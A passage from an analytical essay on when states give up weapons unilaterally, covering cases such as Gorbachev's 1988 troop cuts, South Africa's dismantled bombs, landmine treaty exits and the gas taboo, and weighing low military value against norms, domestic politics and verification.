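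The cost saved ($C$ in the decision rule) was probably the main reason here, though it was too small to matter in most of the earlier cases. Gelman (1989), in *The Soviet Turn Toward Conventional Force Reduction*, a study for the US Air Force, concluded that economic pressure was overwhelmingly important and that political credit in the West was a useful by-product. Savranskaya and Blanton (2008), in *Reagan, Gorbachev and Bush at Governor's Island*, put more weight on diplomacy, because Gorbachev designed the speech to speed up arms reductions and engage the incoming American president. The November notes support Gelman's view, since Gorbachev told his colleagues that the economic reforms mattered most, but he needed their consent and may have chosen the argument that would win it.

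American analysts had not expected a cut on this scale. In an intelligence estimate finished about two weeks before the speech, they reasoned that Moscow would prefer to trade its forces for Western reductions, though it might make a few small unilateral gestures. On the day of the speech, Doug MacEachin, who ran the CIA's Soviet analysis, told senators that if his office had predicted a cut of 500,000 a week earlier, "we would have been told we were crazy." The analysts had applied something close to the strong version of the claim and got the wrong answer. They had a good idea of what the forces were worth to Moscow but underestimated how badly Gorbachev wanted the money.

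The cuts were a real military loss. The National Intelligence Council judged in October 1989 that they would significantly reduce Soviet combat power in Eastern Europe, where the number of divisions would fall from 30 to 24. But the army kept its best equipment. It withdrew older T-64 tanks from East Germany, kept the newer T-80s there, and enlarged the remaining divisions' artillery battalions from 18 guns to 24. Many of the withdrawn tanks went to units and depots inside the Soviet Union, although Soviet spokesmen had said that the army would destroy them.

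Whether this counts as a counterexample depends on whose opinion we take as the state's. In the marshals' view, the Soviet Union gave up something important and got no promise in return. But Savranskaya and Blanton found that the military had no part in the real decision, and Gorbachev valued the surplus tanks much less. Without those 10,000 tanks, the Soviet Union would still have had about 34,000 west of the Urals, while NATO counted roughly 16,400 of its own in Europe. The last 10,000 tanks add much less military value than the first 10,000. Still, Gorbachev knowingly gave up some military advantage without requiring NATO to match it. This refutes the strong version if any loss of marginal value counts, but not if leaders must have considered the loss substantial.

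### South Africa's six bombs

*Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993) disclosed that South Africa had built six of a planned seven atomic bombs and then destroyed them. Each bomb contained 50–60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and had an estimated yield of 10–18 kilotons, according to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*. South Africa did not require any other state to disarm. Stumpf, who headed the country's Atomic Energy Corporation, called South Africa the only state to have willingly given up such a capability and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

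Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, describe a three-step nuclear strategy that P. W. Botha, then defence minister, approved in 1978. South Africa would at first neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would consider telling the United States or another power privately, hoping to frighten that power into helping. If no help came, it would consider revealing its weapons publicly, perhaps by testing one underground.

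Officials still took this plan seriously in 1988. Between June and October, Armscor, the state arms company, built a hangar over one of the old test shafts in the Kalahari Desert to check that the shaft was still usable. Armscor also planned to replace all seven bombs with improved models by 2000. A government that thought the bombs useless is unlikely to have checked the shaft, although companies do sometimes keep programmes going for their own sake.

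The threat then shrank quickly. In December 1988 South Africa, Cuba and Angola signed an agreement under which Namibia would become independent and 50,000 Cuban troops would leave Angola. The Berlin Wall fell the following November. In September 1989 De Klerk, the new president, told his advisers that the country could end its isolation only by dismantling both apartheid and the bombs. In February 1990 he ordered the bombs destroyed. Technicians took them apart one at a time, so the country kept some deterrent until they reached the last one.

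South Africa's nuclear weapons lost value because the threat they were meant to deter was disappearing, whereas germ weapons had lost value because nuclear missiles took over their role. In the invented units used earlier, if an enemy withdraws and a state's expected loss from attack falls from 100 to 5, no weapon can be worth more than 5 to that state, however destructive the weapon is. De Klerk said much the same when he called the deterrent "superfluous" and an obstacle to better foreign relations.

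De Klerk gave this account in 1993, however, and Barletta and Ellington report that officials destroyed the last policy papers on the programme on the day of the speech, so historians can't check what the government believed in 1989. Many people have suspected that white leaders did not want to leave the bombs to a Black majority government. That motive would also have made the bombs less worth keeping, at least for the people deciding. The dates fit de Klerk's account well enough that South Africa is a poor counterexample. It valued its bombs in 1988 but gave them up after the reason for having them had largely gone.

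### Short-range nuclear weapons in 1991

On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would scrap all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, about 1,300 artillery shells and 850 warheads for the Lance missile. He also took tactical nuclear weapons, those intended for use in battle, off surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft. These and other reductions helped halve the American nuclear stockpile between 1990 and 1994, the largest fall in so short a time, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018).

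A few years earlier, parts of the American government had defended some of these weapons. The navy's opposition to limits on submarine-launched cruise missiles had helped stall a nuclear treaty in 1988. NATO had been planning a new short-range missile until the 1989 upheavals in Eastern Europe made it politically impossible, as Gelman noted that December. But Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser, had argued since the mid-1980s for banning ship-launched cruise missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*.

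By September 1991, the war the army had bought its shells and Lance missiles to fight was no longer likely. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had dissolved in July. A Lance missile could fly only about 130 kilometres, so one fired from western Germany would have landed in the former East Germany, now part of the same country, or in Czechoslovakia, which was no longer an enemy. The failed coup in Moscow that August also made Washington worry about who would control thousands of Soviet tactical warheads if the country broke up.

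Bush therefore had a great deal to gain from a Soviet response ($R$). Koch calls Bush's measures "unilateral-reciprocal" because Bush acted without an agreement but challenged Moscow to do the same. Bush also had good reason to expect a response. His initiatives took up proposals that Gorbachev had made years before, according to the National Security Archive's *1991 nuclear pullback sparked US Soviet arms race in reverse*. Gorbachev answered with cuts of his own eight days after Bush's announcement.

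Bush left nuclear bombs for aircraft in Europe, calling them essential to NATO's security, and he reserved the right to put nuclear weapons back on ships in a crisis. The withdrawals were very large, but they are the weakest of the three counterexamples because he gave up the weapons whose targets had disappeared and kept the ones his government still thought useful.

### A pledge not to smash satellites

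On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth's surface or from the air. She did not make the promise conditional on what Russia or China did. Five months earlier Russia had blown up one of its own old satellites, creating more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track and forcing the crew of the International Space Station to shelter in their capsules.

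The United States lost little military knowledge by stopping these tests because, as with nuclear testing, earlier tests had reduced the value of the next one. An American fighter had destroyed a satellite with a missile in 1985, and a navy ship had hit another in 2008, so rivals had no reason to doubt that the United States could do it again. The pledge also left it free to keep the interceptors, to practise against points in empty space and to shoot down an enemy's satellite in a war.

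It also had more to lose from debris than anyone else, since its companies and government owned more than half of the world's working satellites. Fragments in a high orbit can stay there for decades and endanger every satellite that crosses it. Another destructive test would probably have done the United States more harm than good. The pledge also brought political benefits. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9, with Russia and China opposed, to call on all states to make the same commitment, and more than 30 governments eventually did. The pledge was a unilateral renunciation, but it is easy to explain without supposing that the United States gave up anything it needed.

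### Landmines return to Russia's borders

If a weapon's value influences whether states give it up, some states should want it back when its value rises. Royse found this with bombs dropped from the air, which the powers were much readier to ban in 1899 than in 1907. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 provided a similar test, and six withdrawals from two treaties followed. The first, the Ottawa Convention of 1997, bans anti-personnel landmines, which are designed to explode when a person steps on or approaches them. The second, agreed in 2008, bans cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area.

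| State and weapon | Joined | Gave notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania, cluster munitions | 2011 | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, landmines | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia, landmines | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania, landmines | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland, landmines | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
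| Poland, landmines | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuanian ministers argued that cluster munitions work well against an attack on a broad front, and that the country should not deny itself a weapon that Russia was using. Lithuania was the first state to leave the treaty banning them. Its neighbours, Latvia, Poland, Belarus and Russia, could not follow because they had never joined.

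On mines, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states said in March 2025 that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. They wanted to give their armed forces more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland's military commander had already called for a debate about mines in late 2024, citing Russia's attacks with large numbers of infantry in Ukraine. Minefields slow such attacks and let a small army hold more ground, which matters to Finland because its border with Russia is about 1,340 kilometres long.

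Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the Ottawa Convention. Its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, so mines may be worth less to it. But its government also argued that leaving would weaken the stigma against mines. Sweden and Germany, across the Baltic Sea, also stayed in. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the treaty does not allow a state to withdraw during a war.

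These treaty exits bear only indirectly on what states do alone, but they are evidence of how a weapon's value affects a state's choices, and they support the weak version of the claim. The weapon was much the same as when these states had renounced it, but the threat had grown, and nearly all the states that left were close to it. They also all stayed in the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, weapons that would have done little to stop Russian infantry at the border.

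A state can leave the mine ban treaty without laying mines. Estonia's defence minister said in March 2025 that his country had no plans to develop, stockpile or use them. For Estonia, the value of leaving lay partly in showing solidarity with its neighbours and keeping Russia uncertain. Poland, by contrast, said in December 2025 that it would start making mines again.

Finland's original decision is harder for the claim to explain. Finland stayed out of the Ottawa Convention for more than a decade while it looked for replacements for the mines its army relied on. It joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines, although Russia, the main potential enemy they were meant for, had never signed. In relation to Russia, Finland had disarmed alone. The replacements and the calmer relations of the time had lowered the perceived value of mines, but probably not to zero. Finland now has to buy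 or build mines again.

### American landmine policy

The United States never joined the Ottawa Convention. Clinton refused to sign it in 1997, mainly because American commanders counted on mines to defend South Korea. Since then its policy has changed with almost every president:

- In 2004 George W. Bush dropped Clinton's goal of eventually joining, but promised to stop using mines that stay active indefinitely. The army could keep mines that destroy or deactivate themselves.
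- In 2014 Barack Obama banned the use of anti-personnel mines outside the Korean peninsula.
- In 2020 Donald Trump allowed commanders to use self-destructing mines anywhere.
- In 2022 Joe Biden restored Obama's limits.
- In December 2025 Pete Hegseth, who headed the Pentagon under Trump, ordered those limits lifted.

The military value of a mine cannot have risen and fallen as often as the policy has changed. Outside Korea, the party in power predicts the policy better than any change in the threat does. Neither Obama nor Biden gave up mines in Korea, where officials saw a definite use for them. Presidents seem to have been freer to act on political grounds where the military stakes were lower, which roughly fits the decision rule.

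In November 2024 Biden agreed to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, though his administration had restricted them two years earlier because of the harm they do to civilians. Lloyd Austin, his defense secretary, explained that Russian attacks now began with soldiers on foot, ahead of the armoured vehicles, and that Ukraine needed something to slow them down. The administration's view of the harm to civilians had probably not changed, but the mines had become more useful.

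### Could new biology bring germ weapons back?

A war made mines more valuable though the mines had changed little, whereas germ weapons might become more valuable because scientists learn to make better ones. Cross and Carus, in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (2025), consider whether advances in biology, including work that uses AI, will draw states back to germ weapons, and conclude that this is very unlikely.

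They mainly argue that states have never found much military use for germs. By their count, only about two dozen countries have had organised programmes since 1900, and the number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Most programmes employed fewer than 100 people and never had an effective weapon. Only the United States and the Soviet Union are known to have developed ways of spreading germs on a large scale, and only Japan has used them widely in war, against China. In several countries, scientific advisers pushed for a programme first and looked for a military purpose later.

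Cross and Carus accept that technology influences how useful germ weapons seem, but deny that a new capability creates a wish to use it. A government still needs money, facilities, experienced staff and repeated real-world testing, which computer models can't replace. They consider AI's effect on this work unproven. They also reject the idea that germ weapons are a poor country's substitute for nuclear weapons. A state has to announce a deterrent for it to work, but it has to hide germ weapons because nearly every country has joined the treaty that bans them.

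They argue that rivals' suspicions have not set off an arms race either. Russia has spent years accusing the United States of running secret germ-weapons laboratories, and no country appears to have started a programme in response.

Much of this is convincing, but two of the arguments are weaker than they look. Cross and Carus treat the rarity of germ warfare as evidence that germs are not very useful, but fear of retaliation or disgust could also explain it, and the American trials in the Pacific suggested that germs could work. They also say that the number of states pursuing germ weapons is at an all-time low, while warning that intelligence agencies can hardly detect small secret programmes. American agencies badly underestimated even the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, so a low count today is only modestly reassuring.

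Better biology might answer some of the objections that American officials raised in 1969, by making a disease more predictable or letting an attacker vaccinate its own people in advance. It could do much less to shorten the days before victims fall ill, and it would not change the fact that a nuclear power already has missiles. Cross and Carus add that the COVID-19 pandemic probably made leaders warier of releasing anything contagious. For a nuclear-armed state planning a large war, germs would probably still add little military value, even if they became much more useful in themselves.

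They make an exception for small-scale secret operations, such as assassinations, sabotage, and attacks on crops and livestock. In these operations it can help that a germ or toxin acts slowly, because the attacker is gone before anyone notices, and the victim's government may never be sure there was an attack. The stock the CIA kept after 1969 fits this exception.

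## Do moral norms, domestic politics or verification explain the record better than low value?

Cross and Carus infer that biological weapons have little use in war partly from how rarely states have used them. This kind of inference can make it impossible to refute the claim that states give up only weapons they can spare. If giving up a weapon proves it was useless, every weapon states gave up was useless, whatever their leaders thought at the time. A fair test needs evidence of a weapon's value that does not depend on what later happened to it.

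### Evidence from before the decision

The best evidence of a weapon's military value is in doctrine, budgets, training and staff papers that predate the decision to give it up. Any of these can mislead. Armies write plans for weapons they never expect to use, legislators pay for weapons whose production employs their voters, and a service's own staff tend to defend its equipment. The evidence is more convincing when several kinds agree, as in 1969, when the small American stock of biological agents and the shrinking research budget matched what the National Security Council staff wrote.

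Gas looks much more useful than its critics suggest. Price and Tannenwald point out in *Norms and Deterrence* that armed forces often assessed it favourably, and that experts never settled the argument over its usefulness. They think moral prohibitions helped keep both gas and nuclear weapons out of use, and they reject "the realist dictum that only useless weapons are banned."

Low value has several rivals as an explanation, and each predicts something different.

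| Explanation | A state gives up a weapon when | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Low marginal value | Leaders think it adds little to their other weapons | Leaders give up a weapon they rated highly |
| Moral norm | Owning or using it would disgrace the country | Governments openly defend the weapon once it becomes useful |
| Military habit | The armed forces never built their plans around it | A service loses a weapon that is central to its plans |
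| Domestic politics | The public objects and few officials defend it | A government gives up a weapon that its public has never heard of |
| Verification | Rivals can check on each other without learning too much | Rivals refuse a limit that they could easily check |

The cases already described suggest that some of these explanations are incomplete. Gorbachev cut tanks that his marshals wanted to keep. De Klerk ordered South Africa's bombs destroyed three years before he told the public they existed, so public pressure to give them up can't have been the reason.

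### The taboo on gas

Price and Tannenwald's best evidence comes from wars in which one side had gas and the other could not have retaliated in kind. They list the Korean and Vietnam wars, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. In the Second World War, the United States did not use gas against Japanese troops on the Pacific islands, even though they fought from caves and tunnels, where it would have been very effective. Price and Tannenwald say the United States had no retaliation to fear.

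The Pacific example is less clear than they suggest. American troops fought most of those island battles while Germany was still in the war, and Germany might have treated gas attacks on Japan as permission to use gas in Europe. That objection doesn't apply to the later wars. Low value doesn't easily explain the Pacific case either, because gas would have reached soldiers whom explosives often could not. But these are all decisions not to use a weapon, and a government can find a weapon too shameful to use first and still want to own it, as the United States did when it kept a large stock of gas throughout.

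The taboo began partly because gas seemed unimportant. In 1899 delegates at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas, largely because no such shells existed and they did not expect the ban to matter. After the First World War, chemical companies and gas-warfare departments in the United States and Britain exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs and protect their budgets, which frightened the public into demanding a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban on the first use of gas. Delegates accepted it because they thought it merely repeated earlier promises. The treaty never came into force, but negotiators used its wording as the basis for the Geneva Protocol.

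The low value that delegates placed on gas in 1899 helps explain how the prohibition started, but it can't explain why governments kept repeating it after gas had injured about a million soldiers. Price and Tannenwald argue that each ban gained authority from the one before.

Richard Price traces the much older ban on poison to rulers who had no defence against it and wanted it kept out of struggles for power. *Poison Weapons Taboo* contrasts his view with a theory that people inherit a disgust for toxic substances. Price offers his account as an alternative to the low-value explanation, but it partly resembles Earl St. Vincent's objection to submarine bombs. A ruler with guards and an army gains little from poison and has much to fear from it, whereas a servant with a grudge may have no better weapon. Poison therefore has high absolute value but low marginal value for the people who make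 the rules.

The best sign of a norm is a change in what governments are willing to say in public. Germany defended its first chlorine attacks by arguing that gas was no crueller than artillery. In the American debate on the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed argued that using gas against what he called a "savage race" was kinder than using bayonets and shrapnel. Iraq used gas in the 1980s but admitted it only in the last year of its war with Iran, when it claimed a right to defend its territory while supporting the general ban. Price and Tannenwald conclude that by then governments could no longer call gas humane.

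Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, made a similar argument about the sarin attack near Damascus. Both sides in Syria denied using gas, and he thought the outcry had strengthened the taboo. This reasoning could also become circular if both restraint and outrage at an attack count as evidence that the norm works. The argument could still be proved wrong if governments openly defended gas as an ordinary weapon, as Germany did in 1915. But denial is easy. Assad went on using chlorine for years while denying it, so the norm affected his statements more than his conduct.

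### Weapons that armies never made their own

Legro (1997), in *Which norms matter*, tested whether norms or military habit better explained wartime restraint. He compared three limits that states discussed or agreed between the world wars: on submarine attacks against merchant ships, on bombing civilians and on gas. Only restraint on gas lasted through the Second World War. The rules on submarines were clear and widely accepted, yet they collapsed quickly, so the strength of a rule on paper did not predict whether states would follow it.

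Legro thought the habits of each armed service predicted restraint better. The German navy had planned to use submarines against merchant shipping and soon pushed past the limits, whereas the British navy thought mainly in terms of battleships. Most armies regarded gas as foreign to the way they fought and lacked the training and equipment to use it on a large scale. A weapon that doesn't fit how a service fights also has few defenders when a government considers giving it up. That may be why the Joint Chiefs defended germ weapons less firmly than gas in 1969.

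Habit and value are hard to separate, because an army that has never practised with a weapon will expect little from it and may be right. Habit is a better explanation than low value only when officers neglect a weapon that would have served them well. The Pacific caves may be such a case, although American leaders also had political reasons for restraint.

### What survey experiments measure

If norms or domestic politics restrain leaders, the public should object to certain weapons even when those weapons would be militarily useful. Survey experiments can test this by describing the same attack to different groups while changing one detail.

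In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave about 750 Americans a fictional news story in which al-Qaeda was working on a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could destroy the laboratory with nuclear or conventional missiles, and the predicted number of civilian deaths was the same for both. The nuclear strike always had a 90 per cent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 per cent chance, depending on the participant's group.

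When both strikes had the same chance of success, about 19 per cent of people preferred the nuclear one. When the conventional strike's chance was only 45 per cent, about 51 per cent did. The nuclear weapon worked equally well in each version, so the experiment in effect held its absolute military value constant and varied its marginal value over the conventional substitute. A difference of 45 percentage points in the chance of success raised support for the nuclear strike by about 32 points. Four in five people preferred conventional missiles when the chances were equal, which suggests some dislike of nuclear weapons, but Press, Sagan and Valentino concluded that the dislike was too weak to call a taboo.

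Later experiments mostly find that support for nuclear use can be high, but their explanations differ. Schwartz (2024) surveyed people in the United States and India, varying which country carried out a nuclear attack. Schwartz reports in Lawfare that support was no lower when an allied or partner country was responsible, at between 37 and 54 per cent. American planners in 1950 had instead expected foreigners to object more than Americans would. None of the targets in Schwartz's scenarios had nuclear weapons, so the results can't show how people would feel if they expected nuclear retaliation.

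*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports online experiments that began in 2019 and used versions of an invented war with Iran. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino designed the original story to resemble President Truman's choice in 1945. The paper concludes that people have no general attitude to nuclear weapons in war, because their answers depend on the situation, how they think, and personal differences such as political identity and a wish to punish. This finding is a problem for any single explanation, including military value.

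Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that imaginary crises lack real political stakes, so they ran an experiment before the 2016 American election that used Donald Trump's actual statements about nuclear weapons. *Nuclear Shibboleths*, a review of research on why states have not used nuclear weapons, calls the survey evidence impressive but contested and criticizes the theory behind it.

Opinion on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, varies in a similar way. Carpenter (2013) surveyed 1,000 Americans for *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* and found that about 55 per cent opposed such weapons and 26 per cent favoured them. Opposition was higher among veterans and military families than among the general public, and highest among troops on active duty. The armed forces therefore do not always want a new weapon, and their members can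 have scruples about one, as civilians can.

Michael Horowitz then asked a similar question in two experiments that added military conditions. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* describes a talk in which he said that people's moral qualms disappeared when they learned that adversaries were already developing and deploying the weapons. Americans were also more willing to use autonomous weapons that would protect American troops. Carpenter (2016) disputed his interpretation in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*. Horowitz (2016) replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* that her survey had been his starting point and had shown widespread opposition.

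Carpenter's and Horowitz's surveys on autonomous weapons partly measured different things. Carpenter asked people what they thought of the weapons themselves, while Horowitz told some people that the weapons had a particular advantage or that a rival was building them. A government that wanted such weapons would make the same arguments in public, so Horowitz's survey is probably a better guide to how opinion would change in a crisis. Carpenter's is probably a better guide to opinion before anyone makes the military case.

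These experiments support the view that moral objections weaken as a weapon's marginal value rises. But their participants were ordinary people asked about using a weapon in an emergency, whereas renunciation is usually a peacetime decision by a few officials. Public pressure also requires an attentive public, as there was in 1969.

### Inspectors who learn too much

Verification is a rival explanation for why states so often keep their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arms control fails mainly because inspection good enough to catch cheating can also expose a state to attack. Their formal model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. Leaving out a discount for future gains, a deal without inspections can hold only if

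$$[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \geq \lambda G - k$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and $\tau$ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. $S$ is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and the rival can offer this saving as a reward for compliance. $G$ is what the cheat gains by becoming armed, and $k$ is what the attempt costs. The left side is the reward that a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is the temptation to cheat.

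Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\lambda$ is 0.1, $S$ is 20, $G$ is 100 and $k$ is 2, so the temptation is 8. If spies and satellites have a 0.1 chance of detecting an attempt, the expected loss is 3.8 and the deal fails. If inspectors raised that chance to 0.5, the expected loss would be 11, which is enough for the deal to hold. But if the inspectors also learn where the inspected state keeps its missiles, the inspectors' government might do better by attacking than by keeping the deal.

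Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s because Saddam Hussein expected the United States to use the inspectors' findings to overthrow him, not because he had weapons to hide. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without inspections. Limits on battleships were more successful because spies could count the ships. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

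The difficulty of verification also depends on the technology. Inspectors need less access when they can easily tell a military item from a civilian one, and they learn fewer unrelated secrets when a technology has only a few uses. Long-range missiles meet both conditions fairly well. Civilian and military nuclear work can look alike, but both take place at a limited number of sites, so many states accept intrusive inspections there. Warships have many uses but are easy to recognise. Drones and cyber weapons look much like civilian products and depend on technology found throughout the economy and the armed forces, and states have agreed on almost no limits on them.

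All this explains agreements. It applies only indirectly to a state acting alone, by affecting what that state can expect from rivals, the $R$ in the decision rule. Soviet officials would have had more reason to relax after 1969 if the United States had given up weapons they could count.

Low value can also make verification less necessary. If becoming armed is worth only 25 to the cheat in the example above, the temptation falls from 8 to 0.5, and the deal holds without inspectors. The 1972 convention on germ weapons had no inspection system, and the United States could accept that more easily because it had already decided it did not need such weapons. But the Soviet Union cheated, as one would expect if its leaders thought they had more to gain, or less to fear from detection, than the Americans assumed.

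### Judging a weapon before anyone has used it

Officials have to forecast a new weapon's value, and their forecast can change before the weapon does. In 1899 Britain did not ratify the ban on dropping bombs from balloons. By 1907 its leaders feared that air power would threaten their naval supremacy, so they supported renewing the ban, while France, Germany and Italy, which had made more progress with aircraft, opposed it. Britain became more willing to ban the weapon because it expected the weapon to be powerful and other states to benefit more from it. Royse's rule that states restrict effective weapons least leaves out this motive.

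Explosive bullets are a similar case. Inventors first designed them to blow up ammunition wagons, but by 1867 some versions also exploded inside a human body. Russia offered to give them up if other states did, possibly to stop its rivals from adopting them widely. Britain insisted that the St. Petersburg ban apply only between the states that signed it, which left Britain free to use the bullets in its colonial wars. This suggests that the British government still thought they were useful.

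In the 1890s Britain began making a bullet that expanded on impact, called the dum-dum after the Indian factory that made it. The army wanted it because ordinary rifle bullets often left small wounds that did not stop an attacker. At The Hague in 1899, other states likened it to the explosive bullet and banned it over British objections. By 1907 the British government had accepted the ban to protect its reputation, although some officers still wanted the bullet. This is decent evidence that a norm can make a state give up a weapon its army values, though Britain kept its rifles and the ban also bound its main rivals.

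Sweden and Switzerland first proposed banning blinding lasers in 1986, when most governments thought such weapons were science fiction. Campaigners compared them to the gas that had blinded soldiers in the First World War. Early in 1995 two laser weapons that could blind people went on sale, and governments began to take the danger more seriously. The US Defense Department had opposed a ban but reversed its position under pressure from Human Rights Watch and other groups. It cancelled its research programme shortly before a negotiating meeting, and states agreed on the ban later that year.

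The Americans gave up little, because they acted when they expected a treaty, and the treaty still allows lasers for other purposes even if they blind someone by accident. But low value had not been enough to produce a ban in the 1980s, when the lasers were further from deployment and few governments cared. Campaigners needed the weapon to seem close enough to deployment to frighten people, but not so useful that armies would insist on keeping it.

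### How a norm can lower a weapon's value

So far norms and value have appeared as competitors, but a norm can also reduce what a weapon is worth to its owner. A weapon helps only if leaders are willing to use it, so its marginal military value is roughly

$$M = a \times v$$

where $v$ is the security it would add if leaders were certain to use it when needed, and $a$ is the chance that they actually would. Suppose $v$ is 20 and $a$ is 0.9, which makes $M$ 18. If disgust at the weapon reduces $a$ to 0.2, $M$ falls to 4. Officers who don't expect to use the weapon then stop training with it, so $v$ falls to 10 and $M$ to 2. If giving the weapon up would bring savings and political gains worth 3, the state would have kept it at 18 or 4 but gives it up at 2.

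Officials writing a staff paper after the norm took hold but before the decision would honestly report that the weapon added little, and a historian who relied on their paper would attribute the renunciation to low value alone. Evidence from before the decision therefore avoids circularity but does not rule out the influence of a norm. To do that, the evidence must date from before the norm took hold or explain why officials thought the weapon was weak.

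Something like this probably happened with gas. Historians commonly cite the armies' lack of preparation as one reason gas was not used on the battlefields of the Second World War, and Price and Tannenwald attribute this lack partly to legal and moral opposition. They make a similar argument about nuclear weapons, which American leaders came to see as out of proportion to most military aims and therefore less useful.

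In 1969, by contrast, the main military objections to germ weapons were that they acted slowly and that nuclear weapons were an alternative. Neither objection depended on morality, so low value explains that case better than moral norms do.

A norm against first use also reduces the value of a weapon much less when a state keeps it for retaliation. Reagan could restart nerve gas production in 1987, despite decades of stigma, because he presented it as a way to retaliate against a Soviet attack. When Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the value of landmines, Norway kept its ban on them but Finland and Poland did not. If stigma had been the main reason those countries gave up their mines, a growing threat should have made less difference.

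Guided nuclear weapons with small yields may provide a harder test. They could destroy some targets with far fewer civilian deaths than older warheads. If leaders have avoided nuclear weapons mainly because the damage seemed disproportionate, the smaller weapons would be more useful and easier to justify, so restraint should weaken. If the taboo covers every nuclear weapon regardless of size, as Price and Tannenwald believe, we should expect leaders to hold back even when a small one would work better than anything else they have.

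## What can cases of low-value weapons tell us about a high-value technology?

Most of the weapons that states have given up unilaterally were worth little to them at the margin. In the few apparent exceptions, such as Gorbachev's tanks, the leader thought he could bear the loss. To judge whether a state would give up a very valuable technology, we need to know how often states that held something valuable gave it up. Even a long list of renunciations can't tell us this, because it leaves out the states that kept what they had.

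### The weapons missing from the list

Suppose a historian could rate 100 weapons by what officials thought of them at the time, and got these invented results.

| | Given up | Kept | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value weapons | 18 | 42 | 30% |
| High-value weapons | 2 | 38 | 5% |

Of the 20 weapons that states gave up, 18 had low value, or 90 per cent. States do hardly ever give up valuable weapons in this case, but the 20 renunciations alone cannot show that, because they leave out the weapons that states kept. If only four high-value weapons had ever existed and states had kept two of them, the list of renunciations would be identical, yet states would have given up half of their high-value weapons and less than a third of their low-value ones.

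The general relation is

$$P(\text{given up} \mid \text{high}) = \frac{P(\text{high} \mid \text{given up}) \times P(\text{given up})}{P(\text{high})}$$

A list of renunciations provides only the first term on the right, which is 0.1 in both versions. The other two terms require a count of everything that states kept. In the table they are 0.2 and 0.4, so the answer is 0.05. Histories that cover failed bans, as Royse's does, include some of the weapons that states kept, but they leave out those that nobody seriously proposed to give up, such as ordinary artillery.

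Easy cases reveal little about hard ones for another reason. Under the decision rule, if a state gives up a weapon whose perceived marginal value $M$ is 0.5, we learn only that the combined gains were more than 0.5. They might have been 0.6 or 60, and we would need to know which before guessing whether the same government would have given up something worth 20.

A weapon that a state keeps gives an upper limit instead on how much military value the state will give up. Nixon's 1969 review provides both an upper and a lower limit, since the gains from renunciation outweighed what he thought germ weapons were worth but not what he thought gas was worth. Both limits come from the low-value end of the arsenal, however, and nobody in the review proposed giving up nuclear missiles.

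### Promises that ask for little

Political scientists faced the same problem when they studied why states keep treaties. By the early 1990s, a group of scholars had found that states mostly comply with their agreements, even though hardly anyone punishes violators. They concluded that enforcement matters little and that future treaties could do without it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion drawn from it. They compared that reasoning to a school board member who cuts rehearsals by 75 per cent and decides they are useless because her orchestras play no more wrong notes at concerts than those in a neighbouring district. The orchestras may simply have switched to easier pieces. Governments also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one they expect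 to break.

To correct for this, Downs and colleagues proposed measuring a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model of a tariff agreement, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperation as the cuts get larger. A cut of 5 per cent can be sustained if each side would respond to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

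Downs and colleagues then looked at American arms agreements since 1945 and found most of them shallow. The first agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was not building any more. The second, in 1979, would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70 per cent. The agreements at the end of the Cold War were much deeper on paper, and START cut strategic warheads by about 40 per cent. They hesitated to count these agreements because the Soviet system, whose plans they would have used for comparison, was disappearing. They remarked that nobody would measure NATO's effect by comparing Germany during the Second World War with Germany after it.

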